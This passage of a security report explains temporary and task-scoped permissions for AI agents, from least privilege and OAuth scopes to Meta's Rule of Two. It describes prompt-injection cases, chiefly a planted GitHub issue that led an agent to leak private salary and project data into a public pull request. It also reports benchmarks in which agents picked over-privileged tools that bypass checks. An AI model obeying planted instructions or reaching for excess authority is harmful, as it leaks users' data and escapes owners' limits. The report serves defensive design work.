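# Temporary and context-aware permissions for AI agents

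## How agents get permissions, and what temporary elevation means

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The agent might search the web, edit a file or send an email, and each of these needs a permission, which is the right to perform one kind of operation on one resource. An agent often keeps the permissions it starts with until it stops. With temporary and context-aware permissions, the agent instead starts with few, receives more for a short time when a task needs them, and works within limits that change with the circumstances.

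In this report, a session is one continuous run of an agent, which ends when the software discards the agent's working context. A session may include several tasks. A credential is the token, key or certificate an agent uses to exercise a permission. Fixed permissions are chosen at the start of a session and stay the same until it ends. An agent's baseline is the small set of permissions it holds when it has received nothing extra. An elevation is a temporary addition to the baseline. A lease is an elevation with a set expiry, after which the system withdraws the added permissions without needing the agent's cooperation.

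### One tool call, from request to service

In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) trace what happens when a user asks an agent to put next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. A gateway first checks whether the user may talk to the agent. The runtime, the ordinary program around the model, then assembles a prompt from the request, the session history, stored facts such as the user's location, and descriptions of the available tools, in this case a weather service and a spreadsheet editor.

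The model returns text. To use a tool, it outputs a structured message with the tool's name and arguments, such as a city and a range of dates. Nothing has happened outside the model at this point. The message should then go to a gate, a component outside the model that every action must pass through (known in the security literature as a policy enforcement point). The gate can refuse the action. If it allows the call, the runtime attaches a credential and sends the request to the weather service, which checks the credential and returns a result. The runtime adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. This loop repeats until the spreadsheet is finished.

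Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. They argue that a model's choice of a tool is a proposal, and that the system around the model should decide whether to authorize it. Many real agents don't clearly separate these steps. Pirch and colleagues studied OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, and three similar agents. In their generic loop for such agents, the runtime reads the model's message and calls the tool without a separate check. Some limits are only written instructions to the model, which later text in its context can override. All four agents enforced file access limits at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text, so an attacker who takes over that code faces no further barrier.

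Many tool calls travel over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface that Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, 2026). The July 2026 version requires each web request to carry the tool's name in a header, where a gate can read it without opening the rest of the message (Model Context Protocol, 2026). That version also dropped the protocol's own concept of a session, so "session" here always means the agent's run. MCP's authorization specification makes support for authorization optional, so an MCP connection is no evidence that anything checks permissions.

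### Identity, authority and scopes

Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and authorization determines whether that party may do what it asks. An agent can prove its identity with a valid token and still lack permission for a particular request.

Role-based access control attaches permissions to a role, such as "payroll clerk", and everyone with that role gets all of them. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014), writing for NIST, the US standards institute, define attribute-based access control as deciding each request using attributes of the requester, the object, the operation and, in some cases, the environment. Roles suit decisions that have to last, while attributes can include the time of day or the current task, so the decision can change while the agent is running.

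OAuth is the usual way to give a program limited access to an online account. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, gives the example of a user who wants a printing service to fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site. She approves the request with a server that the photo site trusts, without giving the printing service her password. The server then issues the printing service an access token, a string that represents a specific scope and lifetime. A scope is a coarse label for a kind of access, such as `email.send`. Surapani and colleagues point out that `email.send` doesn't specify the recipient or the task, and that `files.read` includes no instruction to expire when the task is done.

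### When to decide

A system can decide what an agent may do at three moments, and it knows more at each one.

| Moment | What the system knows | How far one decision reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Session start | The user, the agent and its usual duties | Every task until the session ends |
| Task start | Also what the user has asked for | Every step of that task |
| Each call | Also the tool, its arguments and the earlier steps | One action |

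In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of complete mediation in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. It requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. They were wary of designs that gain speed by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed in the meantime. Surapani and colleagues apply the principle to agents and say authorization should happen at each tool call.

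A gate can check every call an agent makes without making a new decision about the agent's permissions. If it only compares each action with a list that an administrator wrote before the session began, it enforces fixed permissions very well but cannot determine whether the agent still needs them.

### Confused deputies and prompt injection

A confused deputy is a program that someone has tricked into using its own authority on their behalf. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* illustrates this with what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users there could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler could also write to the system's billing file, which ordinary users could not. University of Texas lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, describe how a user could exploit this. The user names the billing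 file as the place for debugging output, the operating system confirms that the compiler may write there, and the compiler overwrites the bills. The compiler had authority from both its user and the system, and the check did not distinguish between them.

Prompt injection does the same to an agent through instructions hidden in material the agent reads, which it follows as if its user had given them. The Record describes a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the screening system to approve the candidate. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), recommends thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" because the technology does not distinguish instructions from data. Developers can train models to resist such text and add detectors for it, but neither makes the model distinguish instructions from data.

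The applicant has no authority over the hiring system, so the hidden text can only cause actions that the agent has permission to take when it reads the CV. If the agent can book interviews only during a scheduling task, the applicant can't use a CV read during screening to book one.

### Temporary elevation before agents

Saltzer and Schroeder also wrote the standard statement of the principle of least privilege, which is that every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Under this principle, an agent session with five tasks counts as five jobs, and a permission set that covers all five gives the agent more privileges than it needs for any one of them.

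"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" calls the harder side of the problem "dynamics of use", meaning how a system establishes and changes the rules about who may access what. It treats this as at least as important as the static rules. For example, it asks whether there is any way that a user named O'Hara could access file X. Answering that requires checking O'Hara's current access, whether O'Hara can change the rule for file X, whether O'Hara can change who may change it, and so on. The same applies to an agent that can ask for elevations, because its real reach includes everything it could obtain by asking. Two further limits follow from this. The envelope is the most an agent may receive through elevation without a change of policy. The ceiling is the set of permissions, or combinations of them, that no session may ever hold, whoever approves.

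Saltzer and Schroeder describe a problem that arises when a file's owner revokes access while someone is using the file. Letting the user finish may be unacceptable if the owner has just realised that the file is sensitive, but cutting the user off immediately may ruin the work.

Operating systems adopted temporary elevation early. On Unix, `sudo` lets an ordinary user run a single command with administrator rights. The general pattern is called privilege bracketing, in which a program takes on a privilege at the last possible moment and drops it as soon as it can. The login program in Version 6 Unix, from the 1970s, had full administrator rights from the start rather than acquiring them when needed, but it dropped them as soon as it no longer needed them.

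Companies apply the same idea to people and call it just-in-time access. An administrator works from an ordinary account, requests a powerful role for a specific task, and loses the role when the task is done or the time runs out. The practice is a reaction against standing privileges, which are powerful rights that an account holds all year but uses for only a few hours.

### What changes when the holder is an agent

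In all these cases, somebody knows where the elevation belongs. The programmer who wrote the login program included the line that drops the privilege, and the administrator knows which server needs repair. An agent, however, chooses its steps as it goes. OpenClaw-style agents learn new jobs from "skills", which are written descriptions of how to reach a goal. Pirch and colleagues show that the same skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the model, the task and whatever else is in the context, so a programmer cannot mark in advance where the agent's authority should rise and fall.

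An agent is also quite different from a service account, the older kind of non-human user, which runs a stable program against predefined resources. Surapani and colleagues note that an agent feeds untrusted results into later decisions and hands subtasks to other agents. Its set of tools can grow without any new code. An agent approved to read a calendar may later be able to reach email or payments because an operator connected another tool. One study they cite counted 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, all dating from between November 2024 and February 2026.

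The Agentic AI Foundation observes that agents can keep running long after the user's first request, so the person who approved an elevation may not be there to notice when it is no longer needed.

A hidden instruction in a web page can make an agent request more access and give a plausible reason for it. Attackers deceive human administrators too, and Pirch and colleagues accordingly treat the model as an untrusted actor, as operating-system security treats the user. Surapani and colleagues assume that models are unreliable but not malicious, and treat their output as one input to the authorization decision. On that view, a request for elevation is good evidence of what the agent is about to do but rather weak evidence of what its user wants.

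### The requirement, in two parts

Suppose the user of the weather agent now asks it to email the spreadsheet to a client. The agent's baseline permissions don't include sending email, so a well-built system grants that permission for this task and withdraws it soon afterwards, which is called temporary elevation. The second part of the requirement is that permissions should change as the task unfolds. If the agent opens a confidential contract while looking for the client's address, the system should narrow what the agent may send outside the company, even though the email permission has minutes left.

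Without moving boundaries, an agent can use a lease for anything within its scope, including the contract, until the lease expires. Moving boundaries without elevation can only remove permissions from a large starting set, so any permission the rules overlook stays available all session. The system can err by over-granting, which gives a task a permission it does not need, or by under-granting, which withholds one it does need.

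An international scientific meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 led to guidance on managing the risks of agents. The guidance draws on the practice of leading developers and defines least privilege for agents as the minimum access necessary for the current task and context, with a scope that adjusts as the task evolves. More access requires explicit authorization, and an agent should not simply inherit it from broad permissions assigned at deployment. The guidance also advises developers to tie permissions to the current task instead of to a lasting agent identity. It is not legally binding, but Singaporean, American and Chinese bodies recommend least privilege in similar terms.

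Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends just-in-time access for operations that need elevated permissions, credentials that expire after 15 to 60 minutes, and boundaries that tighten when an agent handles sensitive data or performs a high-risk operation. Its practical steps give more detail on elevation than on changing boundaries. They include a separate policy for each task's credentials, a fixed maximum for each agent, and conditions on region, resource tags, time and network. They do not explain how the limits should tighten partway through a task because of something the agent has just read.

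AWS also warns against a common practice that resembles temporary elevation, in which operators add permissions whenever an agent hits an access error and never remove them. Permissions can also accumulate, to a milder degree, within a single session. When an MCP client needs a further scope for a request, it is supposed to ask for a new token that covers that scope and all those it requested before. This spares the user repeated prompts, but the client's scopes accumulate unless something else removes them.

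### Deciding by context and deciding by content

A system whose boundaries move can base its decisions on two kinds of fact. Context-aware authorization decides a request by its circumstances (who asked, for which task, after which earlier steps, at what time). Content-based authorization decides by what the request carries or touches (the arguments of the call, the payload, the data in the object). Saltzer and Schroeder give an example of each. A file's owner might allow access only on weekdays between nine and four, which is a rule about context. The owner of a file of salaries might allow access only to those under $15,000, which is a rule about content.

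A context-aware rule can allow a request at noon and refuse the same request at five. A content-based rule gives the same result both times if the data have not changed, so it can work even where permissions are fixed, but it requires access to the data. In the MCP release notes' sample request, the header names the tool, `search`, while the search term, "otters", is in the body. A gate that reads only headers can therefore restrict which tools the agent uses during the current task, but not what it searches for.

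## What goes wrong when permissions stay the same for a whole session

An agent needs different permissions for different tasks, and those needs often become clear only during the task. A fixed set that never blocks the agent's work must therefore include every permission it might need during the session. Most of the time, the agent then has more permissions than it is using, and an attacker's instruction or the agent's own mistake can lead it to misuse the extra ones.

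Fixed permissions cause problems for general-purpose agents, whose users give them several different jobs in one session. An agent that only fetches weather forecasts needs the same permission each time, so a fixed set suits it well.

### A coding agent with one token

GitHub hosts code in repositories, which may be public or private. Outsiders can post an issue on a public repository to report a bug or request a change. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding agent that works on GitHub through GitHub's MCP server. The agent's user signs in with a "classic" personal access token that has the `repo` scope. This gives the agent roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and they work on every repository the user can access.

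A user first asks an agent to summarize the open issues in one repository, which takes two read-only tools. The next task is to fix a failing build, which requires the agent to write code. A later task may involve another repository. The agent uses the same token throughout, and according to GitHub (2022) a classic token can last indefinitely, so its permissions may outlast the session by years.

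### Why the fixed set grows so large

If an agent's permissions stay fixed for a whole session, they must include everything that any step needs, or the agent will be blocked at some point. To avoid giving the agent more than it needs at any step, they must include only permissions that every step needs. A fixed set can meet both conditions only when all the steps need exactly the same permissions.

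In practice F has to be larger than the union, because whoever chooses it doesn't yet know what the steps will be. The cause of a failing build might be in a second repository, so a set that never blocks the repair has to include repositories the agent will probably never open. Noyan says in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that companies typically give an agent its credentials at configuration time and include every tool its role might need. Companies long did the same for staff because nobody could reissue an employee's permissions for every task. But an agent's task arrives as text, so software could work out a permission set for each task, as *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) points out.

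Agents can also get more tools than they need because of how services bundle them. Until December 2025, users of GitHub's MCP server had to load two whole toolsets, 27 tools in all, to get one tool for reading files and another for reading pull requests (proposed changes to the code). GitHub (2025) then let users pick individual tools. This limits what the agent can call through that server, but the server's access token still has the same permissions.

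GitHub (2026) later began hiding tools that a classic token has no scope for. The server checks the token's scopes once, at startup, without considering the task. A token with the `repo` scope can write to repositories, so the writing tools stay available even while the agent is summarising issues. When users connect through OAuth, GitHub's remote server can request another scope when a call needs it, so the technology doesn't require permissions to stay fixed in this example.

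### Measuring the surplus

A simple calculation shows how much more access a token can give an agent than its task needs. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa suggest weighting permissions by what they allow an agent to change, with 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering (changing settings or other people's access). Multiplying each weight by the minutes the agent holds the permission gives a figure in unit-minutes.

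Suppose the user has 50 repositories and the agent can read and write all of them for an hour. To fix the build, it only needs to read one repository for 12 minutes and write to it during the last 6 of those minutes.

| What the agent holds | Calculation | Unit-minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Read and write on 50 repositories for an hour | 50 × (1 + 3) × 60 | 12,000 |
| Read and write on one repository for an hour | 1 × (1 + 3) × 60 | 240 |
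| Read and write on one repository for the 12-minute task | 1 × (1 + 3) × 12 | 48 |
| Read for 12 minutes, write for the last 6 | (1 × 12) + (3 × 6) | 30 |

The token gives the agent 400 times as much authority as the task needs, mostly because it also covers 49 other repositories. The ratio would still be above 300 (6,000 to 18) if reading and writing both had a weight of 1.

Unit-minutes measure exposure, which is how much authority an agent holds and for how long. They don't measure expected harm, which also depends on how likely misuse is and how much damage it would do. Reading a file of passwords counts the same as reading a list of holiday dates. An agent can also leak a private file in seconds, so cutting an hour's access to 12 minutes doesn't make a leak five times less harmful. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that an organisation should forbid actions it cannot undo, or require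 approval for each use.

*CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures surplus permissions by adding one for every permission an agent could use at a step but did not need there. In its simplest example, an agent reads an object, changes a configuration and sends a message. If the agent holds all three permissions throughout, it has two unneeded ones at each step, for a total of 6. If it gains each permission when first needed and never loses any, the total is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. If it holds only the current step's permission, the total is 0.

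They then simulated 12 workflows in file storage, communication and cloud operations, each with four to seven steps. Agents with full access to a field's tools had an average count of 117. About 91 of this came from permissions the workflow never used, 13 from permissions not yet used, and 13 from permissions kept after their last use. Agents that held exactly the permissions their task required still averaged 26. The researchers wrote these workflows themselves, so the results show where the surplus came from but don't estimate how much a typical agent holds.

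Surveys of working systems also find that far more permissions are granted than used, though most of these surveys did not cover AI agents. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Risk Report* (2024) covers 209 million identities, both people and software, in its customers' clouds in 2023. They used 2% of the 51,000 permissions they held, and Microsoft considered half of the permissions high-risk. In the previous year's report, the figure was 1%. The data come from Microsoft's own permission-management product, and some unused permissions may exist for emergencies.

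*Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) examined 447,238 GitHub workflows, the scripts that automatically build and test code. It judged 99.8% of them over-privileged because they could write to their repositories when, in the researchers' view, read access should have been enough. GitHub gave every workflow write access by default at the time, so the figure mostly reflects how few people change a default. The sample also favoured repositories that their workflows update, and some of those workflows presumably needed write access.

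*SkillScope* (2026) confirmed over-privilege in 6,590 of 68,312 published agent skills, or just under 10%. That rate is far below the other figures, but it isn't directly comparable because *SkillScope* counted skills that led the agent to take actions the user's task did not require, whereas the cloud reports counted permissions that nobody used.

### How an attacker used the surplus

In Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner report an attack on an agent much like the one above. They used demonstration repositories rather than a real victim's, setting up a public one with a Pacman game and several private ones with personal information. They then planted a malicious issue in the public repository, as any outsider could have done.

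Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, a short commentary on the attack, quotes the planted text. It praised the project, regretted that its author was not widely recognised, and listed steps to fix this, starting with reading the README file of all the author's repositories. (A README is a repository's introductory page.)

The user made a harmless request for Claude 4 Opus, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, to look at the open issues in the Pacman repository. The agent read the planted issue, fetched data from the private repositories and put it in a pull request on the public one. The pull request contained the names of private projects, the user's salary and their plans to move to South America.

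The user's task required permission to read issues in one repository. The attack also required permission to read private repositories and to open a pull request, and the token granted both. Willison calls the combination of private data, malicious instructions and a way to send information out the "lethal trifecta". If the token had only allowed reading the Pacman repository, the agent would still have seen the malicious instructions but would have had no private data to leak.

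Claude Desktop, the application running the agent, asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, so an attentive user who kept the prompts on could have stopped the attack by refusing the pull request. But Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

Invariant Labs argued that GitHub could not solve the problem alone, because no tool had been tampered with and it did not consider the server's code to be at fault. In December 2025 GitHub added two protections against planted instructions. Its MCP server now strips invisible characters and hidden markup from issues, but instructions in plain words still get through. An optional lockdown mode keeps the agent from seeing issues on public repositories written by people who lack permission to change the code. This would have blocked the planted issue, but it also blocks genuine bug reports from outsiders,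 which a maintainer may want summarised. Both protections limit what the agent reads, but neither changes the token's permissions.

### How an agent uses the surplus by itself

Agents also choose tools with more privilege than they need when nobody is attacking them. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a benchmark for measuring this. Each of its 544 simulated scenarios gives an agent a task and six tools, three ordinary and three with more privilege. Any one of the six can complete the task. In one scenario, the agent has to record an employee's new manager. It can use the normal personnel system, which validates and logs the change, or write directly to the employee database and bypass those checks.

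The ordinary tools return temporary faults unrelated to permissions, such as a connection error. The agent has five turns. The benchmark counts a choice as over-privileged if the agent uses a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones. Six of the 11 models made such a choice in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.

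Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran all the scenarios on eight models. The over-privileged rates for the five larger models ranged from 1.5% to 38.4%. Two smaller Qwen models picked a powerful tool in only 8.1% and 6.1% of scenarios when every tool worked the first time. With temporary errors, their over-privileged rates were 56.6% and 63.4%, so an ordinary server fault was enough to push these agents towards tools with more privilege than they needed.

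The exact percentages should be treated with some caution. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 55.9% in the original study and 12.9% in the rerun. The tools were simulated, and real sets of tools seldom offer six ways to do the same job. The benchmark also counts tool choices rather than damage, and many of those choices would have done the job without causing any.

### A fixed set that is too narrow

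GitHub also offers fine-grained tokens, with more than 50 separate permissions that a user can set to no access, read, or read and write. A fine-grained token limited to reading the Pacman repository would have stopped the attack. It would also have stopped the agent from fixing a build there or reading any other private repository the user asked about.

Sometimes a user can't create a suitable narrow token. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* lists gaps that the company is working to close. For example, users can't use a fine-grained token to contribute to a public repository where they are not a member, or to access several organisations at once. A volunteer who fixes bugs in other people's projects may therefore have to go back to a classic token, which grants broader access.

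*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures under-granting as the share of a task's required calls that a defence denies. The paper also reports the unneeded calls the defence allows, because a system could avoid denying any required calls by permitting everything, or avoid allowing any unneeded ones by refusing everything.

A narrow set of permissions also tends to grow, because people who receive many requests for more access are likely to approve broad ones so they can keep working. When permissions are fixed, the user can add access only by starting again with a larger set, which then covers every later task.

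### Would a fresh session for each task be enough?

Ending the session after each task is good practice because it discards the agent's working context and any malicious instruction in it, but it does not change the token. It would not have prevented the Pacman attack, which took place entirely within one task that began with one request.

If each new session also comes with a credential that covers only its task, the exposure in the build example falls from 12,000 unit-minutes to 48, against a minimum of 30. That may well be enough for short tasks with predictable needs, where elevation would add little. On longer tasks, the agent may discover that it needs a permission the credential doesn't include, and it will also hold some permissions before it needs them and after it has finished with them.

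Yu and colleagues tested leftover permissions with a small model, Qwen2 7B, in a simulated email task. The agent had to read a message, draft a reply, send it and archive the original. After sending the approved reply, it received a fake delivery receipt with instructions to send a second email to an outsider. The model tried to do so in all 12 runs with the fake receipt. The email went out in all nine runs where the agent kept its permission to send, including the three where it had started with exactly the permissions the task required. In the other three runs, the system withdrew each permission after the step that needed it, so it blocked the second email, and the agent went on to archive the original.

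The test covered a single workflow with one weak model, and a stronger model might have ignored the receipt. The system also had a list of what each step required in advance, which a real system would have to work out. Still, the test shows that a permission can be appropriate for the task and become dangerous after the step that needs it is over.

Invariant Labs proposed limiting an agent to one repository per session. That rule would have stopped the Pacman attack, because the agent had already read from the public repository when it turned to the private ones. The rule also blocks legitimate work that spans two repositories, such as moving private code into a public project. In their proposal for elastic privileges, Parkinson and colleagues note that splitting that job into two sessions doesn't remove the risk if the second session uses the private data again. They suggest that the owner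 approve an exception, or that a trusted step clean the material before it goes to a separate session.

### Would better-behaved models make the surplus harmless?

Some models already use excess permissions much less than others, and training can reduce this use. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B specifically to prefer less powerful tools, and its rate of over-privileged choices fell from 64.9% to 27.0%. The models in both ToolPrivBench studies and the May 2025 model used in the Pacman attack are older than the leading models of late 2026, which may do better.

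General safety training did not reliably reduce over-privileged choices. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after training them to refuse harmful requests. Both became far more likely to refuse, but the rate of over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in one and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. A request to update a personnel record isn't harmful, so there is no obvious reason why learning to refuse harmful requests would stop a model from choosing the most powerful way to make the update.

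Telling the agent about privileges helps more. In the rerun, Parkinson and colleagues labelled each tool with its privilege level and told the agents to use the least privilege they could. The share of scenarios that Qwen3.5-397B finished without a powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%, though it still used a powerful tool in 39.3% of scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 hardly ever made an over-privileged choice even without this help, but it completed only 19.9% of the scenarios. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, got three temporary errors and reported that it had failed.

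An agent can also pass a security test while it still has permission to take a harmful action. Sharma and colleagues describe an agent that reads a landlord's notice and raises a scheduled rent payment from 1,100 to 1,200. An instruction planted in the notice tells the agent to redirect a different scheduled payment to an attacker. If the model ignores the instruction, a standard security test records a completed task and a failed attack. The test doesn't show whether the system would have allowed the redirected payment, and a later injection may be more persuasive.

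Noyan argues for removing surplus permissions because an agent cannot misuse a credential it does not have, however it reasons. Removing them doesn't prevent misuse of the permissions a task needs. The rent change and the attacker's payment both use the tool for updating scheduled payments, so withholding the tool would block both. To allow only the rent change, the system has to check which payment the agent is changing and where the money will go.

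## Setting the limits before a task starts

Before an agent does anything, its surplus permissions have to be identified so that they can be removed. An organisation can do part of this once for all tasks, by listing what the agent can reach and then setting a baseline, an envelope and a ceiling. The rest depends on the task, so the system has to work out a starting set of permissions for each user request.

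### List what the agent can reach

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security teams, recommends an inventory that records each agent's owner and purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take. The inventory should also include credentials that the agent never sees. Parkinson and colleagues treat every operation that an agent can cause the surrounding software to perform as part of its authority, whether the agent or a tool server holds the credential. If an operator shows a coding agent only two of the GitHub server's tools, the inventory should still include everything the server's token allows, because a faulty or compromised server can use all of it.

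General-purpose tools need particular care. A shell runs any command the agent types, so the agent may be able to use other credentials stored on the same machine. OpenAI warns that a shell with unrestricted network access can bypass higher-level controls. Microsoft (2026) also recommends that teams record whether an agent acts under its own identity, a user's, or a mixture. Otherwise, after an incident, the logs may show which tool the agent called but not who authorised the call.

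An inventory goes out of date. A connector that is read-only today may gain a write operation in its next update, and OpenAI recommends keeping the new operation unavailable until its owner has reviewed it.

### Class the operations by power

Many platforms already rank their operations. GitHub's repository roles, from least to most access, are read, triage, write, maintain and admin, and AWS sorts every action into list, read, tagging, write or permissions management. Parkinson and colleagues reduce such scales to reading, writing and administering.

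A power class describes what an operation can change, but not how many things it can change. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) reports that Microsoft's own scale gives the same level to a grant that reaches 355 endpoints (addresses at which software can call a service) and one that reaches 11. The inventory should therefore list the resources alongside the power class.

An operation's class can also fail to reflect its consequences outside the software. OpenAI's guide describes an invoice agent that tries to renew a document-signing subscription that is about to lapse. The vendor and amount may be within the agent's limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do. Whoever classes the operations should mark those that commit the organisation to something, even when they use the same payment tool as routine invoices.

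Power doesn't capture confidentiality either, so Parkinson and colleagues give each permission a set of properties as well as a class. The properties record whether the permission exposes the agent to untrusted input, gives it sensitive data, or lets it send things out or change something.

### Set the baseline, the envelope and the ceiling

In the worked example by Parkinson and colleagues, a user has one public repository, contributes to another, and owns 48 private ones. The user's coding agent has the following limits.

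| Limit | Who sets it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The agent's owner | Reading issues in the two public repositories |
| Envelope | The agent's owner | Reading and writing the contents of all 50 repositories, and opening pull requests |
| Ceiling | The organisation's security team | No deleting repositories, no administrative changes, and no session that combines untrusted input, sensitive data and an outward channel |

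The agent holds its baseline permissions at all times, so the baseline should include only permissions that most tasks need and that are safe to hold permanently. Parkinson and colleagues would use an audit to propose adding any elevation the agent keeps requesting and removing baseline permissions it has stopped using. The owner decides whether to add an elevation, because frequent need doesn't show that permanent access is safe. Microsoft suggests building roles around the smallest meaningful unit of work, such as creating a draft ticket, with separate roles for reading and writing.

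The permission envelope has to be wide enough for real tasks, or people will keep changing the policy to get their work done. In the example, it covers every repository the user has, so it offers little protection by itself, and a lot depends on how the system decides each request within it. Parkinson and colleagues also charge a price for each elevation.

The ceiling limits what the owner can approve as well as what the agent can do, which is a good reason for someone else to set it. It also applies to the baseline permissions, because otherwise an agent could start each session with a combination of permissions that nobody could have approved as an elevation.

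### Why the ceiling has to forbid combinations

Limiting each operation on its own would not have stopped the Pacman attack, because the user might legitimately want the agent to read an issue, read a private repository or open a pull request. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) describes a similar case, in which text hidden in a web page leads an agent to read a file and send a URL. Both are normal tool actions, and hardening each tool server against familiar bugs doesn't account for what can happen when one agent uses two servers that both work correctly. Surapani and colleagues identify the lack of limits on accumulated authority as one of the main gaps in existing mechanisms.

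Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a ceiling on one such combination. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- it can process untrustworthy input
- it can access sensitive systems or private data
- it can change state or communicate externally

If a request needs all three and the agent can't start a new session with a fresh context, the agent should not act autonomously. It needs a person's approval or some other reliable check.

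Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant that reads the inbox, summarises it and sends replies. A spam message contains instructions to collect private emails and forward them to the attacker. The developer can block this attack by letting the assistant read messages only from trusted senders, by running it in a test environment without private data, or by letting it send only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. The last option keeps most of the assistant's usefulness, but the user has to read the drafts with some care.

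The rule covers the worst effects of prompt injection and is meant to cover little else. One of Meta's examples is an internal coding agent that can access and change production systems. It complies with the rule because its developers filter out untrusted material, but it could still break production by mistake. Meta calls the rule a supplement to least privilege, and a ceiling that includes it still needs its bans on individual operations such as deletion.

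Teams of agents can get around it, too. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026), whose title refers to a formally verified operating-system kernel, points out that the rule examines one agent at a time, so a team can break it although every member complies. One agent might read outside emails and pass a summary to a colleague that has customer records and can make payments. The paper proposes a check on the whole team:

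1. Label each tool function according to whether it returns untrusted input, returns private data, or changes state or sends something out.
2. Draw a graph of the paths that text can take between agents.
3. Find every agent that untrusted text can reach, and every agent that private data can reach.
4. Flag any agent that is in both groups and can change state or send something out.

In the paper's repaired team, models read only a few parsed fields from what an outside sender wrote, so untrusted text reaches no agent and the team passes.

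All of these checks depend on the labels being correct. Parkinson and colleagues note that a single tool wrongly labelled as having no outward channel would let the forbidden combination through. Web browsing is easy to mislabel because it looks like reading, but an agent can put private data into the address it requests, which sends the data to whoever runs the site. Meta's travel assistant therefore opens only addresses from trusted sources, not ones the agent has constructed.

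### Why the properties outlast the permission

Suppose the coding agent reads a public issue, gets a lease on a private repository, copies some code into its context and returns the lease. It then asks to open a public pull request. A gate that checked only current permissions would allow this, because untrusted input and an outward channel are an allowed pair. But the private code is still in the agent's context, and the agent could include it in the pull request.

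Parkinson and colleagues therefore attach the properties to the session. Let Π be the set of properties of every permission the session has held so far, including those it has lost, and let Q be the properties of the permission the agent now requests. The gate refuses the request if Π ∪ Q contains all three. In their simulated attack, the agent asks to open a public pull request while it holds private repositories, and asks again after the system has withdrawn them. The gate refuses both times. (The simulation illustrates the rules and is not a test of a real agent.)

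The record lasts until the session ends, when the system must also discard any memory or cache that could carry the same data into a later session. The agent must not be able to clear its record by opening a new session, so in this design a new session begins only when the owner starts a task, and sub-agents inherit the properties of the agent that created them.

Meta is a little more permissive and allows a session to start with web access and outward communication, then make a one-way switch to internal systems with communication disabled. Parkinson and colleagues also keep a record of the outward channel, so their gate would block the switch. Meta's version seems reasonable if closing the channel stops the agent from sending out any private data it reads afterwards. It would fail if an earlier step had left something running, such as a rule that forwards new mail.

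Lasting properties block much legitimate work. Moving private code into a public project is one example, and answering customers is a more common one. A support agent uses all three properties when it reads a message from outside, looks up the customer's account and sends a reply. Someone has to approve the reply, or a trusted program has to reduce the message to a few safe fields. Meta concedes that some agents people want are hard to fit into the rule, such as background processes where human approval is disruptive.

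The ceiling also blocks more work when the security team defines the properties more broadly. Meta counts any change of state, but in the example by Parkinson and colleagues, only writing to a public repository counts as an outward channel, so an agent that has read public issues can still fix private code. It could not if every write counted. A small baseline leaves more combinations available later. If the baseline includes reading public issues, every session starts out marked with untrusted input and cannot combine private code with a public pull request, even for a task that doesn't need the issues.

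### Derive the starting set from the task

The baseline, envelope and ceiling stay the same from task to task, but each task starts with its own selection of permissions from within the envelope. There may be no single right selection. An agent that needs a client's phone number might find it in the address book or the mailbox, and neither permission includes the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* shows that a task can have several minimal sets of permissions with no rule for choosing among them, and recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

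Noyan built a dataset to test how well software can make this choice. It contains 600 office tasks for an imaginary company with six departments, each labelled with the minimum permissions it needs from a list of 15. A language model wrote the tasks and labelled them in separate passes. Human reviewers checked 60 tasks and agreed with the labels almost perfectly (a Cohen's kappa of 0.967, where 1 is complete agreement), although agreement was measured after the reviewers had settled their differences.

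*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, from September 2026, uses the dataset to test a design with three layers. An agent receives a permission only if all three allow it:

- a role limit, which is fixed for each department
- a classifier, which reads the task description and predicts the permissions it needs
- a list of banned combinations, which Noyan wrote by hand from the company's policy

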